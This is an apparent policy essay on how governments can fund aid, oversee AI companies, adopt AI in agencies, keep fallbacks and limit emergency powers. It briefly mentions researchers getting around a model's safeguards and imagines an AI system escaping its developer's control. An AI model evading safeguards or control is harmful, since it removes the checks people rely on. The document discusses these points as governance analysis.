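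In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to prevent fraud and make payments faster and fairer. Federal officials sent teams of specialists to help states, and many states added identity checks and compared claims with other states' records. But in 2023 Congress took back $1 billion of the money, and several states still hadn't replaced their main systems. A similar surge today would also bring AI-written claims and forged payslips.

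### Aid that starts by itself

The lapse of the $600 supplement is the best argument for putting aid in a standby law with an automatic trigger. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed one in 2019. The government would send payments to households when the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

Sahm designed the rule to catch recessions early, but it would miss a slow loss of jobs to AI. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, the gap would never reach half a point, and the rate could climb from 4% to 8% over ten years without triggering a payment. The rule can also react too soon, as in mid-2024, when it signalled a recession and none followed. A second trigger at a fixed unemployment rate, such as 6%, would catch the slow rise.

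Legislatures give up some control over spending when they pass such a law. They can keep much of it by capping the total cost and requiring a vote to continue the spending beyond a year. Congress should hold that vote before the money stops, so that a deadlock doesn't cut off support overnight.

Simple payment rules matter as much as triggers. The US tax agency already had addresses and bank details for most adults, and it paid about 80 million of them within three weeks of the law creating the first pandemic payments. People who didn't file tax returns had to register and often waited months. Britain's tax authority opened its furlough scheme a month after ministers announced it, because employers already reported every worker's pay. Employers claimed most of the wages of staff who had no work, so millions of people didn't have to file individual claims. Furloughs suit jobs that will come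 back, so they would help less with jobs that AI has replaced for good.

A government could prepare by choosing a benefit formula now and requiring every office to show each year that its software can apply the formula to last month's wage records. Legislators should know in advance if an office can't calculate a percentage of earnings. A flat payment is still a reasonable fallback if it is low enough that most people don't receive more than they used to earn.

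Reserve funds can cover the first months of a shortfall. During the pandemic, more than 20 states emptied their unemployment funds and borrowed from the federal government, and California still owed about $20 billion in 2025. Nearly every state must balance its budget, so states without reserves tend to cut staff in a downturn, just when people need them. But a reserve worth 5% of output would cover a permanent shortfall of 1% of output for only five years, and the legislature would need to change the tax system in that time.

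### Companies with more money and information than the state

A state that relies on taxing profits depends on a few large taxpayers. Ten companies pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, so a decision by one of their boards can cause a shortfall in the national budget. Governments that relied on AI companies for both revenue and software would find it even harder to refuse them.

Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. They have trouble hiring people who could close the gap. In 2025 AI companies reportedly offered a few top researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, while the ordinary federal pay scale topped out at about $195,000.

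Companies can also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It copied a method that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024, when they spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate's banking committee. Brown lost, though perhaps only because Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. Such spending can also influence legislators it doesn't target, who see what happened and may avoid the subject.

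The state still has powers that money can't easily buy. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it did this to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to learn about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and its staff published findings a year later. A subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, is stronger but can lead to long court fights. Both tools work only if officials know what to ask for. An administration can also use them to harass a company that criticises it, so courts need to be able to review the demands quickly.

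Officials can ask better questions when the government has its own experts. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 and recruited researchers from leading AI companies, partly by paying more than usual civil service salaries. Staff who expect to return to the industry may be reluctant to offend potential employers. A ban on joining a company they recently assessed would reduce that risk but would also put off some applicants.

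Bank regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, where they can read internal reports and question staff. A government could do the same at AI companies, with a legal right of access that the company can't withdraw. Examiners' warnings should have a deadline, after which a company that hasn't resolved them faces a penalty or restriction. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't acted forcefully enough. Because examiners work in secret, a legislative committee should be able to see what they found and what their agency did about it.

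### Would a state that needs citizens less serve them less?

New taxes might keep a government solvent but weaken its ties to its people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits rather than on citizens' labour would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

Oil states give the argument some support. Several Gulf monarchies raise little tax from their citizens, pay for generous services and hold no elections that could change the government. But researchers disagree about whether oil is the cause. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 reported no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969,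 and it remains one.

Norway is therefore a fair counterexample to the claim that such revenue must corrupt a state, but only a partial test, because Norwegians still pay income tax and the state still needs them as nurses, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a government that could do without both its citizens' taxes and their work.

Another reply is that democracies already look after people who do little paid work. Pensioners receive a large part of public spending in most rich countries, largely because they vote in high numbers. Votes can therefore protect people who have little economic leverage. But workers also expect to retire and have their own reasons to defend pensions, so votes might not be enough if nearly everyone lacked economic leverage.

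A consumption tax doesn't guarantee that the state will depend on its people. Every shopper pays it, but if most shoppers live on government payments, the state is only taking back part of what it gave them.

Citizens might keep more leverage over the government if they held shares in their own names, because a government that wanted the income would have to tax them and face them at the next election. Alaska's oil fund gives residents some of this leverage. It has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. But the state owns the fund, so residents had no legal right to the money when the governor cut the payment by about half in 2016 to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents could still respond at the polls, and the next governor won office in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount.

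## How much of its own work should government hand to AI?

A government short of money and specialists has an obvious reason to hand some of its work to AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that doing so either too slowly or too quickly would endanger the US federal government.

If agencies adopt AI too slowly, they can't follow what faster companies are doing, and those companies end up regulating themselves. Power may also shift within government, because agencies that can handle more work tend to take on more responsibility, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts when Vaintrob wrote. If agencies move too quickly, errors spread before anyone notices them, and whoever controls a system can influence decisions without appearing to. Officials who depend on a company's software may also find it harder to oversee that company.

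A slow start also makes a later rush more likely. After a serious cyberattack or an embarrassing failure, a president might order agencies to automate within months. By then the systems would be more capable and harder to test, and there might be fewer companies selling them.

Vaintrob prefers measures that make AI adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, cleaning up data and simplifying the rules for buying software. She doesn't recommend a single speed, because nobody controls adoption across the whole government. Safeguards should be easy to follow, since agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

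She thinks planners neglect two scenarios. In one, the federal government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. Her proposed backstops include independent auditors that could act in the government's place, institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and safety arrangements made directly with AI companies. These might keep some work going, but private auditors don't answer to voters, so mistakes would be harder to correct. In the other scenario, the government adopts AI late and in a hurry. For that, she wants standby teams of experts that agencies can borrow quickly, tools that have already been tested, and a list of known failures.

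One critic objected that she had given no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. The critic also argued that officials who rely on AI would be more reluctant to restrict it, and that governments regulate AI weakly because they lack the will, which better tools won't supply. She replied that governments need both will and competence, and that companies would have more influence over officials who had no expertise of their own or depended on a single supplier.

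### The gap in 2026

Government employees now use AI about as widely as other workers. In the last quarter of 2025, 43% of public-sector employees in the United States used it at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector, according to Gallup figures in Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. Frequent use was slightly lower in the public sector, at 21% compared with 25%. These comparisons make government adoption look stronger than it is, because government has a larger share of office jobs. In finance, 40% of employees used AI frequently.

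The bigger difference is in management. Only 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector, so many officials are probably deciding for themselves what to ask a chatbot.

The number of formal projects has grown too. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI that civilian agencies reported for 2025, up 69% in a year. Some of that growth comes from clearer reporting rules. Five large agencies account for over half of the total, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in testing or earlier stages.

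Agencies classed 445 uses of AI as high-impact, meaning that the output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. They must describe how they tested each system, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of that information. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders can't tell. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies also removed the equivalent label from 32 uses, nine of them in law enforcement, usually because the software was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Under that definition, software can go without the label even if an official approves nearly everything it recommends, because the official still formally makes the decision.

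### What real deployments show

Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The software only did simple arithmetic, but a far more capable system would have applied the same unlawful rule and might have written more persuasive letters demanding payment.

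In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and foreign nationality was one of the model's risk factors. The model selected many of the families caught up in the resulting scandal, but a harsh reading of the law ruined them. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a minor error, and the courts allowed this until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

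Involving staff in automated decisions prevents fewer errors than people hope. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. The agency later reversed 85% of the roughly 40,000 accusations the software made alone, and 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but 44% is still a very high reversal rate for decisions that involved staff.

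The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending, is the closest example so far of a rushed rollout. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) found that DOGE had produced little savings and few successful automations. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used AI to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The software read only the first few pages of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

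Weather forecasting has gone much better. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, began running an AI model as part of its regular service. The model beat the centre's physics-based one on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Results for office work are less clear. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 officials, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department evaluated its own Copilot trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

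Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and the centre kept its old model running alongside the new one. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake, because many people don't appeal. This comparison gives some support to Vaintrob's view that gradual adoption is safer, although the checking probably helped the forecasters more than the slow pace did.

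Agencies have no ready-made test of how well AI agents would do their work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to screen 1,304 papers that present tests for AI agents. They found no test that met all their criteria, which included using realistic public-sector tasks, covering a whole process, and reporting cost and fairness as well as success. Testing the whole process matters because, in the Dutch and Michigan cases, designers concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

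The table suggests how much to hand over now, judged by how a mistake would come to light.

| Task | How a mistake comes to light | Reasonable role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting weather or workload | Measurements soon afterwards | Produce the forecast, with the old method kept running |
| Sorting post and transcribing meetings | Staff usually notice | Do the work, with spot checks |
| Choosing whom to investigate | Rarely, since nobody examines the people it passes over | Suggest cases, while staff pick some at random |
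| Refusing a benefit or reclaiming money | Often only if the person appeals | Assemble the file for an official who decides |

Accuracy is one reason to keep officials involved, and moral judgment is another. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy needs officials capable of moral judgment both to carry out the legislature's laws and to preserve long-term stability for the public and the government. An official can refuse an unlawful instruction, leak it or ask a lawyer about it. But this protection is unreliable. Some Robodebt staff objected, and their managers went ahead anyway.

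### Could AI make agencies easier to inspect?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a much more ambitious case for adopting AI. When a new technology causes problems, governments create expert agencies to deal with them. In 1871, for example, a train crash near Boston killed 29 passengers, and investigators found that the railway company had broken no law. Commissions of railway experts could write better rules, but judges, legislators and voters had trouble understanding what the experts did. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap".

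American law responded by making agencies follow procedures, such as giving reasons and keeping a record that a court can read. Over time the procedures became a burden. The federal government recently took three years to change one number in its limit on fine-particle air pollution. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

Caputo thinks AI could make it cheaper to understand what an agency does. A judge's clerk could ask software which assumptions a pollution limit depends on and what would follow if one of them were wrong. Agencies could then do more complicated work without becoming harder to oversee. Caputo proposes three legal changes to make this possible:

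- A "Model and System Dossier" would record what each AI system is for, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version it used.
- A "material-model-change trigger" would require a new legal process when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. If a new version began refusing claims without a doctor's letter, for instance, the agency would have to treat that as a change of policy.
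- Under "deference to audit", judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI for quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the workload.

Caputo says current AI is good enough for this, with careful testing in each field. The idea that courts could one day verify whether a system had pursued only lawful aims is more speculative.

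In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) argues that Caputo considers what agencies can produce but leaves out what officials want. Agencies often settle a policy before they write the formal explanation, so AI would help them justify the same choice more convincingly. AI would also let companies cheaply flood an agency with technical comments. If officials can no longer tell informed comments from imitations, they may discount all of them, and knowledgeable people will stop writing.

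In a short reply, Caputo accepts that more capable agencies might not be more accountable and that legal reform is probably necessary. But Caputo thinks AI might also improve officials' incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agencies directly. Caputo considers it an open question whether people will use AI this way.

Robodebt supports Broughel. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that debts could not lawfully rest on averaged income. Officials left that problem out of the proposal to the cabinet, and a better writing tool would not have made them include it. The federal inventories also support Broughel, since agencies must already describe their safeguards and mostly don't do so in full. Michigan's case favors Caputo. An audit comparing a few hundred of the software's fraud findings with the judgment of experienced staff would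 probably have exposed the problem within weeks.

Their disagreement is partly about who holds the evidence. An agency can polish its written reasons, but it would have more trouble hiding a pattern in its decisions from someone who could test the system. An auditor could submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's nationality, and see whether the decision changed. Caputo's proposal would therefore be much stronger if courts and legislative auditors had the right to run such tests themselves instead of relying on the agency's dossier. Agencies would resist that, with fair concerns about claimants' privacy and fraudsters learning how to pass.

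### When the Pentagon removed Claude

In 2026 the US military had to replace an AI model that it had built into its daily work. The model, Anthropic's Claude, was the first to run on the military's classified networks and was part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

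Installing another model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A contractor quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) expected that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, some analysis of large data sets went back to being done by hand, according to Circlo.

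The department missed its end-of-August target and stopped using Claude in early October, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report. The change took about seven months, which was faster than the contractor predicted, though the date doesn't show whether the replacements work as well. Unlike most agencies, the Pentagon chose when to start, had plenty of money, and could turn to other large suppliers. By the end of August its main AI portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

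Courts have disagreed about whether the government went too far. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently blocked a wider campaign against Anthropic, which had included telling contractors not to do unrelated business with the company. The judge left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, 17 former officials asked that court to reconsider, warning that the ruling threatens every defense contractor (Vincent, for the news site DefenseScoop).

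Both sides' worries apply to civilian services too. A supplier's terms or an unannounced update can change what a public service does without any vote. But if a government can punish a company for refusing a contract term, other suppliers will hesitate to set limits, including limits that protect citizens. A contract could deal with much of this by listing what the supplier may refuse to support and requiring notice before any change to the model.

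Vaintrob's critic feared that dependence would make officials reluctant to restrict AI companies, and the dispute is some evidence on this too. Dependence slowed the Pentagon but didn't stop it from acting against its supplier. The Pentagon was trying to remove a company's limits on AI, though, so the case is weaker evidence about whether a dependent government would impose limits of its own.

### Fallback capacity

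Suppose an agency receives and decides 1,000 claims a week and loses 40% of its capacity when its AI supplier disappears. If switching suppliers took seven months, the agency would build up a backlog of about 12,000 claims, or twelve weeks' work at full capacity. If it took 30 days, the backlog would be about 1,700.

A second supplier is the quickest fallback, but only if the agency already uses it. The agency could send a tenth of its ordinary work to the second model, so staff learn its quirks and can compare its results with the first model's. It should also check that the two companies don't rent the same data centres. For the most important functions, an agency could keep a freely available model on its own computers. The model might be weaker than the best commercial ones, but no company could withdraw it.

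An agency can switch AI suppliers much more easily if it owns its data in a form that another company's system can read. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, writes that many US agencies bought cloud computing in ways that still tie them to one company. To avoid this with AI, an agency needs to own its case records, the instructions it wrote for the model and a log of past decisions. Most valuable is a set of old cases with answers that experienced staff have confirmed, because the agency can use it to test any replacement in a few days.

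Contracts should cover companies the agency doesn't deal with directly. Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72% of the AI systems federal agencies had fully deployed, and a contractor's product may contain another company's model, as Maven did. An agency should require contractors to name those models, give notice before replacing them and keep the old version running while staff test the new one. Normal commercial notice can be short. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days before it retires a public model.

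The last resort is to do the work by hand. A timed rehearsal of a day or two each year, with the software turned off, would show how many claims staff can decide, how many they get wrong, and how long they take to reach a steady pace. If 100 people can decide only 300 claims a week by hand and the law requires 500 urgent decisions, managers know they need either more trained staff or a simpler emergency rule.

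An agency could limit the cost by giving the full set of fallbacks only to essential functions. Other work, such as publishing newsletters, could stop for a month if the AI failed.

### Losing the skill

Fallback staff also need to know how to do the job. Sahoo argues that when institutions come to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and avoid it, officials get less practice and become less able to contest what the system recommends, which makes further delegation look sensible. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for people, even when AI would decide them more efficiently, because people get worse at deliberating when they stop doing it. The argument rests on theory and simulation.

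Research in other fields suggests that people can lose skill at a task after using AI for it, though the size of the effect in office work is unknown. In 2025, researchers reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help them find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. When these doctors examined patients without AI, they found a growth in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

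Some skills fade faster than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and steer was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and noticing when an instrument had failed. By analogy, a caseworker who has worked with AI for five years might still be able to fill in the decision form but be worse at noticing that a claimant's story doesn't fit the evidence.

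Agencies can slow this loss of skill by having staff decide some cases without AI. If a claim takes four hours by hand and two with software, doing one in 20 by hand raises the total work by 5%. If the agency picks those cases at random and hides the software's answer from the caseworker, it can also compare the two answers to get a continuous estimate of how often they disagree. Robodebt and MIDAS both lacked such a check. New recruits should probably do more cases by hand than experienced staff, because they still have to learn the skill.

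### Oversight that the next government can learn

Even careful safeguards may help a later leader who wants to abuse the system. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that because AI's answers are uncertain, an agency needs a layer of fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records to use them lawfully. This layer determines which actions pass review and which are flagged. It makes open lawbreaking easier to catch, but it also gives the next government a stable boundary to probe for abuses that would pass review.

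A new leader who wanted an agency staffed by caseworkers to investigate political opponents more often than other people would need many of them to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. If an automated system did the review instead, a few loyal officials could draft new criteria for choosing whom to investigate and keep rewording them until the system no longer flagged them. Each step would look like ordinary administration. A leader could also use AI to replace reluctant officials altogether, which would be especially dangerous when emergency powers are involved.

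Peterson's model shows why repeated attempts matter so much. If each attempt has a chance *q* of passing review and lasting long enough to do damage, the chance that at least one of *M* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*M*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (an illustrative value for *q*), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and about 63% over a hundred. The risk also grows as the government applies the same kind of review to more decisions, since each gives the leader another opportunity.

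Extra safeguards can therefore eventually backfire. The first rules and records strongly deter blatant abuse. Later ones add less deterrence but keep making it easier for insiders to predict what will be approved. In Peterson's model, better records for outside overseers always reduce the risk, while more uniform approval criteria help insiders learn what passes. Reforms usually combine the two. A later democratic government may also undo only part of the system, because rebuilding a service that millions of people use is expensive.

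The model contains no data on real agencies. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the people making them can see why a draft failed. Peterson acknowledges that clearer rules could also shrink the grey area a bad leader exploits, perhaps fast enough to cancel the effect. Leaders have also bent agencies staffed by humans. But the concern is practical in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress can no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A new president can therefore change who runs an agency's systems much faster than before.

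Peterson proposes limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy, and making decisions quick to challenge and reverse. These measures would also slow down honest officials, who often need several drafts to get a policy right. A less burdensome addition would be to store every rejected draft where the legislature's auditors and the courts can read it. An official who submitted three versions would have nothing to explain, but auditors and judges could see if someone had submitted a hundred, each worded slightly differently to target the same opponents. The dossier that Caputo wants agencies to keep could include these drafts, as long as the agency can't delete them and the same body keeps the copy when the government changes.

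## How can emergency powers be used and then given up?

When events move fast, power tends to move to the executive, because a president can sign an order in an afternoon while a legislature of several hundred people has to draft, debate and vote. The executive also commands the police and the army and holds most of the information. Governments can act quickly on AI even under ordinary law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

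An emergency power lets the executive act outside ordinary procedures during a crisis. The danger is that a leader will keep the power after the crisis ends.

### Can law bind a government in an emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in 1922 that no constitution can list every threat in advance, so somebody has to decide when the normal rules stop applying, and that person is above the rules: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Germany's constitution at the time let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. After a fire at the parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government used that power to suspend them, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

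Carl Schmitt was probably right that no list of threats can be complete, but that doesn't mean a government in an emergency must be free of all rules. The law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggested that officials facing a catastrophe might do better to break the law openly and let the public approve or punish them afterwards. Otherwise, courts may stretch the law to cover what the officials did, which would leave a precedent for the next leader.

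Ackerman (2004), a Yale law professor writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, argued in *The Emergency Constitution* that leaders who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more panic so they can keep doing it. He wanted to write emergency powers into law and make them hard to renew. Ancient Rome had done something similar. In a crisis, its two chief magistrates could appoint a dictator, but neither could appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. Rome had about ninety dictators over the office's three centuries, and none overstayed.

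### Votes that get harder to win

Ackerman didn't want to replace an elected leader during a crisis, so his plan relies on the legislature. The government could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. After that it would need a simple majority to continue for about two months, 60% for the next two months, 70% for the following two, and 80% for each later two-month extension.

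The table applies the rule to a chamber of 100 members, all voting, in which the governing party has 55 seats.

| When the vote takes place | Votes needed | Votes that end the emergency | Opposition votes the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first week | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| Two months later | 60 | 41 | 5 |
| Four months later | 70 | 31 | 15 |
| Six months later, then every two months | 80 | 21 | 25 |

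At the six-month vote, the government needs 25 of the 45 opposition members, so it loses if 21 refuse. Politicians who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at first and against it later. Ackerman also expects a government to use its powers more gently when it will soon need its opponents' votes.

Those opponents need to know what the government has been doing. Under the plan, opposition parties would hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government would have to give them every document immediately. The committees would report to the chamber before each vote, and another opposition-led inquiry would follow when the emergency ended.

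The government could try to get round the rule by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day. The required majority would therefore fall only as slowly as it rose. If an emergency ended when the government needed 80 votes, a new one a week later would also need 80, and the requirement would take six months to return to a simple majority.

Under Ackerman's plan, twenty-one members could end emergency powers that the country still needed, or demand favours for their votes. He accepts some of that risk because the alternatives look worse. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to 90 days plus one 60-day extension, even if the danger continues, which tempts officials to carry on illegally. Israel can renew an emergency every year by simple majority, and it has been in one since its founding in 1948. Ackerman also admits that his plan suits occasional terrorist attacks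 and would not survive years of constant ones.

A larger gap is that a government with a simple majority could pass the same measures as permanent laws, which need no renewal. Other critics objected to the whole approach. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) attacked the fashionable idea of protecting the constitution by temporarily setting it aside.

### What legislatures and courts did during the pandemic

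COVID-19 let researchers compare how almost every government responded to the same threat at the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over it, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*

In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed the pandemic responses of more than 100 countries, recording the legal basis of each, whether courts and the legislature reviewed it, and whether local governments pushed back. They found more checks on executives than Schmitt's theory predicts. Courts insisted that governments declare emergencies properly, weighed restrictions against people's rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more about the virus. Many legislatures oversaw the response and passed new laws for it.

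Ginsburg and Versteeg think the type of crisis explains this. A pandemic moves fairly slowly, many people have information about it, and the national government needs local ones to carry out its decisions. In a security crisis, the executive holds the secret information and can act alone. An AI crisis could resemble either. A flood of benefit claims would be like a pandemic, since every office can see its own backlog. But if an AI system escaped a company's control, a few company executives and officials might hold nearly all the evidence, and legislators would find it hard to challenge them.

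The survey covers only the first months of the pandemic, and other researchers judge the record less favourably. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* argues that local defiance should not count as a check on power, because local governments are executives too and can overreach. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* reports that parliaments still played only a marginal role more than a year into the pandemic in countries including Australia, Colombia and India.

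*Governance under the Covid-19 pandemic*, which compares Germany with Hungary, finds that parliamentary scrutiny in Germany was very limited at first but the basic system of checks held. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament gave the government the power to rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that power in June, but further emergencies followed. In May 2022, days before the last pandemic emergency expired, the government declared a new one because of the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

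During the Covid-19 pandemic, the V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden that measures democracy, tracked 144 countries for violations of democratic standards, such as emergency measures without a time limit, restrictions on the legislature and attacks on the media. Violations were most common in autocracies, though some democracies committed them too. The institute found no sign that governments with more violations had fewer deaths. Autocracies may have hidden deaths, so their actual results were probably no better than reported.

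### Do governments abuse emergency powers?

Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether governments declared COVID-19 emergencies to save lives or to gain power. They scored each country's constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it gets, such as the right to censor the media. These scores explained the declarations better than public health conditions did. Bjørnskov and Voigt also collected reports of action against journalists and concluded that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the press.

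Their earlier studies, summarised in the same article, are just as discouraging. After natural disasters of similar type and size, more people died in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. Countries that declared an emergency after a terrorist attack were more likely to suffer further attacks and became substantially more repressive.

These results don't prove that emergency powers cause the harm. A country whose constitution gives the president sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals, and governments are more likely to declare an emergency when they expect more attacks. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 has a similar problem. It found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency, but some leaders who declared one may already have been planning to weaken democracy. Still, the results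 give little support to the idea that a government with more emergency power protects people better.

Leaders can also do too little. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* notes that some did almost nothing about COVID-19. Safeguards against the abuse of emergency powers shouldn't make it hard for leaders to use them in the first week of an emergency.

Governors may have a reason of their own to want an early legislative vote on emergency rules, since many American state legislatures curbed governors' emergency powers after COVID-19. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, argues that people may have resisted the pandemic rules partly because state laws let governors make nearly all of them alone. A governor who had asked legislators to approve the rules in the first month might have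 lost a few rules but kept the power to act in the next emergency.

### A British law and an American one

Britain and the United States have each passed a general law on emergencies, with nearly opposite approaches to ending them.

| | UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | US National Emergencies Act 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | No definition |
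| Who starts it | Ministers, acting formally through the monarch | The president |
| First vote | Both houses must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them | None required |
| Expiry | 30 days, after which ministers must make new regulations and win another vote | One year, unless the president renews it |
| How legislators can end it early | A vote of both houses | A law, which the president can veto |
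| Use so far | Never | More than 40 emergencies in force |

The US National Emergencies Act has made it easy to keep an emergency going. Congress gave itself the power to end one by a vote the president could not veto, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it. The act also requires each house to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but for decades Congress didn't do so.

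In February 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. One poll cited by Weitzman (2021) found 37% of Americans approving and 55% disapproving. Both houses voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden took office almost two years later. Congress has ended only one national emergency by law, the one for COVID-19, in April 2023, a month before Biden planned to end it anyway. Courts can limit how a president uses emergency powers, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it ruled that a 1977 emergency law didn't authorise tariffs. But judges rarely question whether an emergency exists.

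Britain's law is much stricter on paper. Emergency regulations can't ban strikes, change the Human Rights Act or create crimes with sentences of more than three months, and a court can overturn them. But ministers didn't use this law during COVID-19. They relied mainly on a 1984 public health law, which let them put urgent rules into force at once and wait about a month for a vote.

South Africa's constitution has a mild version of Ackerman's plan, in which an emergency lasts 21 days and later extensions need the support of 60% of the National Assembly. The government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month for two years without a vote. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees and that India imposed its lockdown by executive order. They conclude that governments treat decrees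 as a substitute for a declared emergency.

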